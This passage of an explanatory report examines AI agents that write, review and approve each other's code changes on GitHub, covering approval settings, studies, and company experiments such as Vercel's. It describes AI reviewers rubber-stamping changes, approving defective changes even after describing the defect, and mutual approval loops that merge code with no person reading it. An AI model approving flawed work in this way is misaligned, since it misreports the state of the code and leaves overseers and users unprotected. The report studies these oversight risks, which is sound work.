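# AI code reviewers that approve each other's changes without human oversight

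## How does a code change get merged, and what may an AI reviewer do?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is merged into the version that everyone uses. Until recently, both the author and the reviewer were people. Software companies now sell AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, for either role. An *author agent* writes and submits a change. A *review agent* examines the change, comments on it and, if an administrator allows it, gives the approval needed to merge it. When agents fill both roles, a change can reach users without anyone having read it. Much of this happens on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, whose rules determine what an agent's approval can do there.

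The *model* is the underlying AI system, the *product* is the tool built on it, and the *vendor* is the company that sells the tool. GitHub sells a product named Copilot, but other companies make the models inside it. In a post of 30 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub states that Copilot's most thorough review tier combines two models from OpenAI with Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. Anthropic also sells its own review tools under the Claude name, so products from two vendors may run the same model.

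### From pull request to deployment

The same GitHub post contains a small change that is easy to follow through the whole process. A few lines of Python in a product catalogue store a copy of each product's record in a fast, temporary cache, so the program doesn't have to query the database every time. Each copy should last 60 seconds, but the code passes the number 60 to a cache that counts in milliseconds. The copies therefore expire after 60 milliseconds, and the cache does almost nothing.

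The team keeps its code in a *repository*, with the official version on the *default branch*. The author, human or agent, edits the code on a separate branch, records the edits as *commits* and pushes them to GitHub. The author then opens a *pull request*, which submits the proposed changes for review before anyone merges them into the shared code.

That starts the *CI/CD pipeline*, the automated steps that build, test and release software after someone proposes or merges a change. At this stage, the pipeline only builds and tests the code. Security scanners such as GitHub's CodeQL may also run. CodeQL builds a model of the code and searches it for known patterns of vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). The cache change would probably pass all these checks. A test that requests a product passes if it gets the right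 one, whether from the cache or the database.

The reviewers then read the change. In GitHub's illustration, three AI reviewers work independently, and all three point out the wrong unit. Two also notice that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One of those two raises a false alarm about missing products, which a file outside the pull request already handles. The author responds by pushing more commits, which an agent can also do. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, commonly has an agent deal with failed tests, review comments and conflicts with other people's changes.

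Once a reviewer has approved the corrected version, someone with the necessary permission *merges* it, which adds the commits to the default branch. *Deployment* puts the new version on the machines that customers use. Some teams deploy by hand, while in others the pipeline automatically deploys whatever is added to the default branch. For teams that deploy automatically, the merge is the last chance to stop a bug before it reaches customers.

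### Comments, checks, approvals and merges

A comment does not block a merge unless the team requires someone to mark every comment as resolved first. Without that rule, the author may ignore the remark about milliseconds.

A *status check* is a result, such as success or failure, that a program attaches to a commit. A failure stops the merge only if administrators have put that check on the list of required ones in the *branch protection rules*, the conditions that GitHub enforces before it lets anything onto a branch. (A newer form of the same thing goes by the name of *ruleset*.)

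An approval is a formal verdict that matters when a repository has a *required approval* rule, which blocks merging until a set number of permitted reviewers have approved. Under such a rule, a reviewer with write access can also block the merge by submitting a "Request changes" review, until that reviewer approves or someone dismisses the review. An approval removes one obstacle to merging, but the merge itself is a separate step.

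Macroscope, which sells a review agent, tells its customers that GitHub treats approvals and status checks as independent gates, so an approving review does not clear a required check that has failed. Whether an AI reviewer's findings can block a merge depends on how the repository is set up. Macroscope's own check is neutral by default and blocks nothing. To make it block, a team must set it to fail when the agent decides a person should look at the change, and then make the check required. Anthropic says the findings from its Code Review product neither approve nor block a pull request on their own, but the product publishes a count of them by severity, which an engineer can use to block merges.

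### Why a second reviewer?

The usual reason for code review is to catch mistakes. The person who typed 60 was thinking in seconds, and a colleague reading the line for the first time is more likely to look up the unit.

The other reason for requiring approval is that the author may not be trustworthy. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so where the rules require an approval and nobody can bypass them, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and someone who steals one programmer's account cannot ship code with that account alone. Auditors call this separation of duties, and in Germany it is known as the four-eyes principle. *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (Cornelißen, 2026) asks what happens to that principle when Copilot approves, and advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before they turn the feature on.

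Coding agents can weaken separation of duties, the requirement that someone other than the author approve a change. If a programmer asks an agent for a change, the agent is listed as the author, so the programmer could approve the change as if a colleague had written it. GitHub prevents this for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who assigned the task does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve. But this protects much less if the other reviewer can be an agent started by the same person. According to Anthropic, separation of duties holds only if the rules require a person's approval, because GitHub can count a bot's approval when the rules require only a certain number of approvals.

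### How GitHub opened approval to machines

GitHub faced the problem of automated approvals some years before Copilot could review code. Its automation service, GitHub Actions, runs scripts in response to events in a repository, and a script can submit an approving review. A programmer could therefore have a script approve their own change. Citing this risk, GitHub introduced a setting in January 2022 that controls whether reviews from Actions count toward required approvals. GitHub let them count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so an organisation that wanted the protection had to change the setting. The setting does not affect reviews that other programs submit.

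At first, Copilot could comment on a change but not approve it. In April 2025, GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* presented the product as a way to start improving code while waiting for a human review. That August, GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* told users that Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which did not count toward required approvals. In April 2026, Microsoft's training material *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* still described the role as advisory and left the final sign-off to people.

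In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year and called review a bottleneck. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders by the security firm ArmorCode, reported by Help Net Security, 40% chose the amount of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. Anthropic and ArmorCode both sell remedies for the problem they describe, but machine approval would probably have little appeal if human reviewers were keeping up.

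From 20 July 2026, turning on GitHub's Code Quality service also created a ruleset that requested a Copilot review of every pull request to the default branch. Users said that adding a reviewer should be their own choice, and GitHub (2026) withdrew the arrangement on 7 August.

On 27 August GitHub extended automatic reviews to pull requests that bots write. Previously these reviews failed because a bot has no Copilot licence to which GitHub could charge them. An organisation can now turn on a policy that allows reviews without a licence, and it pays for them directly. Pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own agent for writing code, used to get only a limited automatic review and now get the full one. GitHub also dropped its size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines.

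The power to approve followed on 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* separates two things that are easy to run together. Every Copilot review now contains an *approval assessment*, which indicates whether the pull request looks ready, and the assessment alone does not count toward any merge requirement. An actual approval does count toward the required number, but Copilot gives none until administrators permit it:

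- An enterprise, the top level of a large GitHub account, can keep approvals off everywhere or let its organisations decide.
- An organisation can turn them on or off throughout, enable them for chosen repositories, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators.
- A repository's administrators can turn them on or off and choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so that it could pass a change to the documentation and not one to the payment code.

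If anyone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval and someone must request a new review. GitHub released the feature as a public preview, its term for a release that is open to customers but not yet final.

GitHub's user documentation from late September describes a configuration in which Copilot leaves "Approve" reviews, but mentions none in which it leaves "Request changes" reviews. According to that description, Copilot can withhold its own approval but cannot block a merge that somebody else has approved.

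Later changes have been smaller. Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026) reports that from 11 September Copilot could mark its own comments as resolved once a later commit addressed them. The magazine labels its articles as AI-generated, so the report deserves some caution. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice of 6 November, announced that administrators could manage review settings programmatically and exempt chosen accounts from automatic review. It also announced a fix that let GitHub Actions and certain other bots again request reviews of bot-written pull requests under one billing setting. It did not announce moving approvals out of preview or turning them on by default.

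### What other products allow by default

Anthropic went further on 23 November 2026 with Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub repositories. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes how the agents divide the work. Code Review examines the pull request. PR Steward repairs failing checks and acts on review comments, but can neither approve nor merge. Claude Approvals approves changes, but stays inactive until the team puts a policy file, written in ordinary language, on the repository's default branch. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require *human sign-off* for others, meaning approval by a named person who is accountable for the change and able to reject it. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are still in beta.

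Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, notes that a team may specify whether the developer who created a change counts toward the number of human approvals. If the developer counts, a policy that requires one human approval doesn't require a second person. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode and make Claude's approval a condition of merging only after they have gained confidence in it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

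Smaller vendors are similarly cautious. cubic can submit a GitHub approval for pull requests that its agent rates as low-risk and free of issues. This feature is off by default, and a "shadow mode" lets a team watch the agent's decisions before they count. CodeAnt also has a shadow mode, and it limits the level of risk that its agent may approve. In Copilot, Claude Approvals and cubic, an agent's approval counts only if someone with administrative rights has chosen to allow it.

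### A merge with no person acting

Enough of those decisions together remove people from the process. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it. This requires the right policy and GitHub's *auto-merge*, which merges a pull request as soon as it meets every rule. All the agents in that case are Anthropic's, but the settings that GitHub and Anthropic describe separately also allow Claude to write a change and Copilot to approve it.

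| Step | Who or what acts | Setting that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change and open the pull request | Claude, on a schedule or in response to an event | Claude's permission to push branches and open pull requests in the repository |
| Repair failed checks and answer comments | PR Steward | An administrator has enabled PR Steward for the repository |
| Request a review | GitHub | The ruleset option "Automatically request Copilot code review"; for a bot author, also the policy that allows reviews without a licence |
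| Approve | Copilot | Approvals switched on for the repository and permitted at the levels above it; the changed files lie on permitted paths |
| Accept that approval as sufficient | GitHub | The rules require one approval and do not reserve it for named people |
| Merge | GitHub | The repository allows auto-merge, and a script or agent with write access has switched it on for this pull request |
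| Deploy | The CI/CD pipeline | The pipeline releases whatever arrives on the default branch |

In the case of the cache, Copilot might comment that the unit is wrong and withhold its approval. PR Steward accepts feedback from other vendors' review tools, so it can push a correction. Another ruleset option, "Review new pushes", makes Copilot review the correction automatically, and the two products can repeat this exchange until Copilot approves. If the repository requires nothing else, such as a passing test suite or scan, the exchange is a *mutual approval loop*, in which agents revise and judge each other's changes until one approves, with no outside check on the result. GitHub then merges the change, and the last person to influence it is whoever chose the settings, perhaps months earlier.

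## Where do agents already review and approve each other's code, and with what results?

GitHub's public records contain many pull requests that one AI agent wrote and another reviewed, but they seldom show whose approval allowed the merge. The best evidence on approvals comes from a few companies, several of which sell AI products, that let an agent approve changes in their own repositories and published the results.

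### AI reviews in public repositories

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted such reviews across public GitHub. For the period from January 2024 to mid-April 2026, they identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one review from an AI product. In 208,145 cases a product reviewed its own work, as when Copilot comments on a change that Copilot wrote. In 45,269 cases, 1.6% of all the pull requests, the reviewer was a different product. (Another 4,773 would be missing if one subtracted these figures from the total, because that many pull requests received both kinds of review and appear in both counts.)

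GitHub does not reliably record whether a person or an agent wrote a change, and agents often work through the account of the programmer who started them. The researchers therefore searched for signatures. Some products add a fixed piece of text to their pull requests, such as the line naming Claude Code as co-author. Others, such as the specialised review agent CodeRabbit, post from an account that only the vendor controls. The researchers did not accept a branch name beginning with "codex/" alone, because any user can choose such a name. They discarded 38% of the 4.56 million pull requests they started with. Nearly all the discarded ones had only a branch name to suggest that an agent was involved.

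The counts are therefore minimums. The 8.8% could be too high or too low, because agents that leave no signature are missing from both the total and the reviewed part, and AI may review their code more or less often than other agents' code.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found fewer than 100 pull requests from the first quarter of 2025 that had both an AI author and an AI reviewer, and about 80,000 from the third quarter. Much of this growth probably reflects new products, since GitHub made Copilot's reviews generally available that April and many of the coding agents were also new. The counts for the fourth quarter are incomplete.

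Copilot accounted for 80% of the reviews in which a product reviewed its own pull requests. It also reviewed changes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 18,114 times, making this the most common pairing of two different products.

| Product that wrote the change | Pull requests it reviewed itself | Pull requests another product reviewed | Most frequent other reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | Codex |
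| Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | Copilot |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | Copilot |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | Copilot |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | Copilot |

These figures partly reflect which vendors offered a reviewer at the time. For instance, Anthropic announced Code Review for Claude Code only in March 2026, weeks before the end of the period the data cover.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted every AI review, including those that consist only of comments, so their data don't show that an agent approved any of these changes. Copilot reviewed about 187,000 of the 248,641 pull requests, or three-quarters, and GitHub did not let Copilot approve changes until September 2026. The researchers also collected no human reviews, so a person may have read and approved any of the changes as well.

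The comments give a first hint about *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a change without an examination that could have led to rejection. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own work, while Codex commented about equally on both. If the products were lenient with their own code, they might have commented on it less. But a minority of pull requests with many comments accounts for most of the difference, and the researchers could not match the changes by size, programming language or repository. They also did not check whether the comments were correct.

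In the same study, CodeRabbit labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's changes as suggestions for restructuring the code, compared with 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's. This may be because the two agents receive different kinds of work.

### How often does a person take part?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked 33,596 agent-written pull requests for reviews by people and by agents. The pull requests came from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They found no recorded review for 20,621 pull requests and reviews only by agents for another 7,625, so 84% had no recorded human review.

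One figure in their text needs correcting. Among the pull requests that did receive a review, they give the share that both people and agents reviewed as 40.34%, but with that figure the three shares add up to 109%. The counts yield the right shares:

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Share of the 12,975 with a review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents only | 7,625 | 58.8% |
| People only | 1,316 | 10.1% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 31.1% |

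(The 40.34% is probably a miscopy of the count, 4,034.)

People may have read some of the changes in the 84%, because the researchers classify a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone read every line and pressed "Approve". In repositories where the data include both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the two show no human participation at nearly the same rate, 69.9% for agents and 69.2% for humans.

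However, the people who do take part treat agents' changes differently from those written by humans. Among the reviewed pull requests in these repositories, people alone reviewed 25.2% of those written by humans but only 8.1% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human-written changes. A person's comment can therefore be a request for more work rather than a judgement on the code.

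The 84% isn't directly comparable to the 8.8% from Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, because it includes every pull request without a recorded review, while the 8.8% covers only pull requests with an AI review. In the popular repositories, agents reviewed 11,659 of the 33,596 pull requests, alone or alongside people. The comparable figure is therefore 34.7%, about four times as high as the 8.8%.

The choice of repositories probably explains most of the gap. Across all of public GitHub, a student's abandoned project counts the same as a widely used library, which is more likely to have a review tool installed. Even within Duma and colleagues' sample, the share of agent-written pull requests with any review rises from 39% overall to 71% in repositories with both human and agent authors. The definition of a reviewer may also matter. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb accepted only reviews with the signature of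 a known AI product. Duma and colleagues divided all reviewers into people and agents, so they may have counted some simpler bots as agents.

The results differ greatly when silent approvals count as reviews. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) checked whether merged pull requests in the open-source AI repositories of 224 organisations had a formal review from anyone other than the author. On GitHub, such a review can be an approval with no comment. About 80% of changes without detectable AI use had one. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, however many pull requests they submit.

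The exception was 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 merged pull requests in some quarter. Their rate of human review was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and later fell below 30%. In a fixed set of active repositories, it fell less, to a median of 40%.

Human reviewers left comments on particular lines in only 20% to 26% of the pull requests from everyone else, which is much closer than the 80% figure to what Duma and colleagues found. The samples also differ, but whether people take part in most reviews or in a minority depends heavily on whether one counts an approval without a comment as taking part. Bodkin and colleagues also found that, by June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with AI use and to 46% for the others.

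### The shift inside one company

Public data leave out the private repositories where companies keep most of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of an unnamed medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

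The company reached its goal after ten months, and most of the strain fell on review. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

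These are the figures that reached the press, for example in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*. Although people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than at the start (68%, down from 89%), the total had grown 3.1 times, so they reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89).

The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved silently stayed at about half. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, but roughly doubled their silent approvals. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since the reviewer may have found nothing to object to, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious mistakes. Still, reviewers are probably reading less closely if they have twice as many changes to read and don't comment more often.

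The 84% refers to reviews, not approvals. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, but He and colleagues do not report how many. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely as the others to receive a human review, so people did not withdraw specifically from reviewing agents' work.

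Quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo earlier changes and are a common measure of quality, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end than at the beginning. Developers opened bug fixes more often after merging an AI-authored change than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, rather than especially busy with repairs.

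He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, which makes it a favourable case.

The slowest tenth of merged changes that a person commented on took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the increase. This slowdown points to the limits of human review. The company became faster overall because it sent fewer changes through human review.

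A survey suggests that many companies have taken some steps in the same direction. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* that 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

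However, 82% of respondents also said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This is consistent with the earlier figure of nearly half if the agent's review usually comes in addition to a person's. Only 22% said that their organisations tracked defects that reach production, so most organisations would have trouble telling whether AI review had helped or done harm.

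### Vercel's experiment

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* is the most detailed account of an agent whose approval replaces a person's. Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building them. A monorepo is a single repository for several products, and this one holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. It receives over 400 pull requests a week. Before the experiment, each one needed a person's approval and took an average of 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review. Yet people approved over half of the changes without a comment, and 18% in less than five minutes.

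Vercel decided to reserve human review for the changes that could do the most damage. It wrote a *classifier*, a program that sorts things into categories, using Google's Gemini model. The classifier reads the changed lines, the title and the description of each pull request, and labels it as one of two types:

- **HIGH** risk, for changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure.
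- **LOW** risk, for changes to appearance, tests and documentation, for restructuring that leaves the program's behaviour as it was, and for new features that are still switched off.

The model has to quote lines from the change and explain its reasoning before it gives the label, so that it bases the label on the code and not on a harmless-sounding title. Vercel tuned it to err towards HIGH, since a needless review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. But if the model finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change LOW.

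Regardless of the model's output, a pull request that changes 100 or more files is rated HIGH, and the owners listed in a file named CODEOWNERS must review any change to their parts of the repository. If the model fails or returns something unusable, the change goes to a human reviewer. Changes from first-time contributors never receive automatic approval.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

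1. The classifier labelled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. Vercel compared them with its own assessment and adjusted the instructions to the model for about three weeks, until the labels were accurate enough.
2. The agent posted each label and its reasons on the pull request, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. The agent approved changes with a LOW label, which satisfied the branch protection rules. Those with a HIGH label received a warning and still needed a person's approval. Engineers could ask for a human review of any change.

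The company also decided beforehand to end the experiment if more than 5.1% of changes were reverts (three times the usual 1.7%), if it had to roll the servers back to an earlier version more than 7.2 times a week, or if the engineers turned against the system. None of these happened, and rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week.

Vercel says that 58% of the repository's pull requests now merge without a human reviewer and the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours. During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review, and nobody reverted any of them. Humans reviewed another 513 low-risk changes, and engineers reverted two of those, or 0.39%. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

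Reviewers also seemed to use the time they saved to look at high-risk changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes received their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. By Vercel's measure, the rate at which they rubber-stamped high-risk changes barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

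### What zero reverts in 671 changes can show

A sample without reverts does not prove that the true revert rate is zero. Vercel therefore gives 0.6% as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, using a method by the statistician Edwin Wilson. The method keeps every possible true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. For *n* changes, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Writing *z* for 1.96 and setting the observed rate to zero, the condition becomes:

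*p* ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* ≤ *z*²(1 − *p*)/*n*. Solving for *p* then gives:

*p* ≤ *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) = 3.84/(671 + 3.84) ≈ 0.0057

This is 0.57%, or about one revert in 175 changes, which Vercel rounds to 0.6%. The same method gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the reviewed changes. The two ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which group had the lower rate.

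If review made no difference and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 low-risk changes, the probability of both landing in the reviewed group would be 513/1184 × 512/1183, or about 19%. The result fits Vercel's conclusion, but it would also fit a modest benefit from human review.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Vercel did not assign changes to the two groups at random. The 513 reviewed changes are 43% of the low-risk ones, the same share that Vercel says received a voluntary review, so the reviewed group appears to consist of changes that somebody chose to have reviewed. Engineers may well request reviews when they are unsure of their work. If so, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, and the comparison understates the value of human review.

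The classifier had also picked out all 1,184 changes as unlikely to cause trouble. At the repository's usual revert rate of 1.7%, 671 changes would include about 11 reverts. There were none, which suggests that the classifier is good at recognising harmless changes, but this isn't evidence about letting an agent approve the rest.

It is also unclear how closely the 58% relates to these groups. In the experiment, 57% of *low-risk* changes skipped review, whereas the 58% refers to *all* pull requests. Both figures can be true of the same period only if nearly every change was low-risk, so the 58% probably comes from a later period, when engineers asked for fewer voluntary reviews.

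Reverts are a narrow measure of harm. If a change makes a product catalogue's cache keep each record for 60 milliseconds instead of 60 seconds, customers still see the right products and no alarm goes off, so nobody has a reason to revert it. Nobody has a reason to revert a security hole either until someone finds it. When engineers do find a bug, they often fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Vercel does not state how long it watched each change for a revert.

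The agent approves a change because the classifier labels it low-risk, and Vercel describes no step in which approval depends on a search for bugs. The cache mistake could therefore pass, since a few lines that store product records more efficiently could get a LOW label even with the wrong unit in them.

More serious changes can get through as well. The classifier gave a HIGH label to 93% of the changes that affected data integrity and 92% of those that affected security. It let the rest through, although Vercel wants a human to review these kinds of change. The fixed rules will have caught some of them, and others may have been harmless, such as a corrected comment in the login code, but the agent could approve any that the rules missed.

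A sample of 671 automatically approved changes is too small to rule out rare, serious flaws. If one in every thousand automatic approvals let through a serious flaw, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in 671. The agent now approves roughly 12,000 changes a year, so that rate would mean about a dozen serious flaws annually.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. The only rollback that followed an incident in the experiment involved a change to the code that redirects visitors from one address to another. The classifier labelled the change HIGH, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel says that the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. Human approval did fail here, but the agent had not found the fault either, since a HIGH label only means that a person should look at the change.

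### Ona, Cloudflare and Customer.io

Three other companies have described agents that approve changes, and they draw the line in different places.

| Company | What the agent may approve | What it leaves to people or blocks | Who merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Changes with a LOW label | Changes with a HIGH label, 100 or more files, or parts of the code with designated owners | Vercel credits the agent in one place and engineers in another |
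| Ona | Changes of fewer than 1,000 lines outside sensitive areas, if the agent finds no problem | Database structure, infrastructure, authentication, audit logs and some others | Always a person |
| Cloudflare | Changes with no findings, minor suggestions or isolated warnings | It withdraws approval after several related warnings and blocks the merge after a critical finding | Not stated |
| Customer.io | Changes below set limits of complexity and risk | Changes to architecture or infrastructure, and those that break compatibility | Not stated |

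None of the four companies reports how many of the approved changes came from agents, so it is unknown how often agents there approve each other's work. Their results are evidence about AI approval in general.

*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes how Ona, which sells tools for coding agents, uses an AI agent to approve low-risk pull requests. The company spent two weeks recording which pull requests human reviewers approved without adding anything, then wrote its rules to match. Unlike Vercel's classifier, Ona's agent reviews the quality of every change as well as its risk. Engineers cannot classify their own changes as low-risk, and the head of product design and engineering must approve any replacement of the underlying model.

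At Ona, a person always merges the change, but that person can be its author. Stark explains that authors now merge immediately, while they still have the change in mind, because approval arrives within minutes. In that case, the author wrote or commissioned the change, the agent approved it, and no other human read it.

The median time from the start of a change to its release fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1, and the number of merged pull requests in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149, with almost the same number of people. These counts overstate the gain if engineers now split their work into smaller pieces, which Stark says they tend to do. He gives no figures for defects or reverts, so we can't tell whether the faster approvals are as good as the earlier ones.

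Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, describes a much larger system in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Up to seven agents check each change on GitLab for different kinds of problem, such as security or performance. Another agent combines their findings, discards those it considers unreasonable and decides whether to approve the change. Cloudflare designed this agent to favour approval, so a single warning does not hold up an otherwise clean change.

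Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 proposed changes. Human reviewers can force an approval by writing "break glass", and they did so 288 times (0.6% of the changes). Cloudflare is proud of this low rate, which suggests that the system rarely obstructs engineers. The rate does not show whether the system's approvals are correct, because the system seldom blocks anything and engineers have no reason to use the override when an agent approves a bug. Cloudflare says that the agents struggle with the wider architecture, effects on other systems and subtle timing errors, and that they do not replace human review. It does not state whether an agent's approval is enough to merge a change.

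At Customer.io, which sells software for sending messages to customers, an AI agent approves over 60% of all pull requests, according to Bates in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. The agent first rates a change by how far it reaches into the system, then raises the rating if the change touches a sensitive area. It considers evidence of quality, such as tests, only after that, because good tests can make a complicated change safer without making it simple.

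The agent also looks for mistakes in the code. In one case, a developer wrote a change to send a few figures about users' activity to an outside service. The tests passed, but the data object also contained the users' names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. The agent noticed this and referred the change to a person.

Bates reports no production incidents after 500 approvals by the agent. By Wilson's formula, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.8%, or about one in 130 approvals. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how well human reviewers would have done on the same changes.

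CodeRabbit's own engineering team also follows this approach. Its chief executive told Kerner that most low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without requesting human review, their changes go to a human reviewer until their record improves.

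## How can agents come to approve a defective change?

In the simplest case, a single review agent misses the defect. The share of defective changes that a reviewer approves is its *false acceptance rate*. If an author agent resubmits a rejected change, each new review is another chance to miss the defect.

### How often does one reviewer miss a defect?

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In early November 2026, each model reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Coding agents had written the changes to fix reported problems, as part of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high *effort*, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers,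 for a total of 810 reviews.

All 90 changes had passed the benchmark's own tests. To find the wrong ones, the researchers used SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests derived from the fixes that Django's developers had adopted. They then rechecked all 90 results against written rules and revised 11, which left 55 wrong changes and 35 correct ones.

The reviewer received the problem report and the full repository, and it could run commands and write its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests or Django's own fix. Its instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, not for issues such as style.

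| Model and effort | Wrong changes approved (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review | Wrong share of approved changes, if 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents | 12.5% |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents | 12.2% |
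| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents | 11.6% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents | 10.3% |

Every setting approved at least 45% of the wrong changes. False alarms were much rarer: Opus rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes at each level of effort. More effort helped all three models, but for Opus nearly all the improvement came between low and medium. Going from medium to high raised its average cost by 27% and caught one more wrong change. (The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance only for Opus, so the results for the other two models are exploratory.)

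The models approved some changes after very little examination. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes, six of them wrong, without producing any reasoning before its verdict. In all three models, every review without such reasoning ended in approval. This is close to rubber-stamping, although a short look may be enough for an obviously correct change.

In many other cases the reviewer found the defect and approved the change anyway. In 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong changes, the reviewer's feedback described the defect that the stricter test checks for, and in another 64 it described part of the defect. Language models classified the feedback, and no person checked the results.

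Opus also seemed to remember many of Django's fixes from its training. When given only the problem report, it could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in those fixes that weren't in the report. Opus approved 71% of the wrong changes when its review drew on a remembered fix and 46% when it didn't. It may have approved changes because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the remembered problems may also have been harder. Opus wouldn't have the same memories of a company's private code.

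### Were the wrong changes really wrong?

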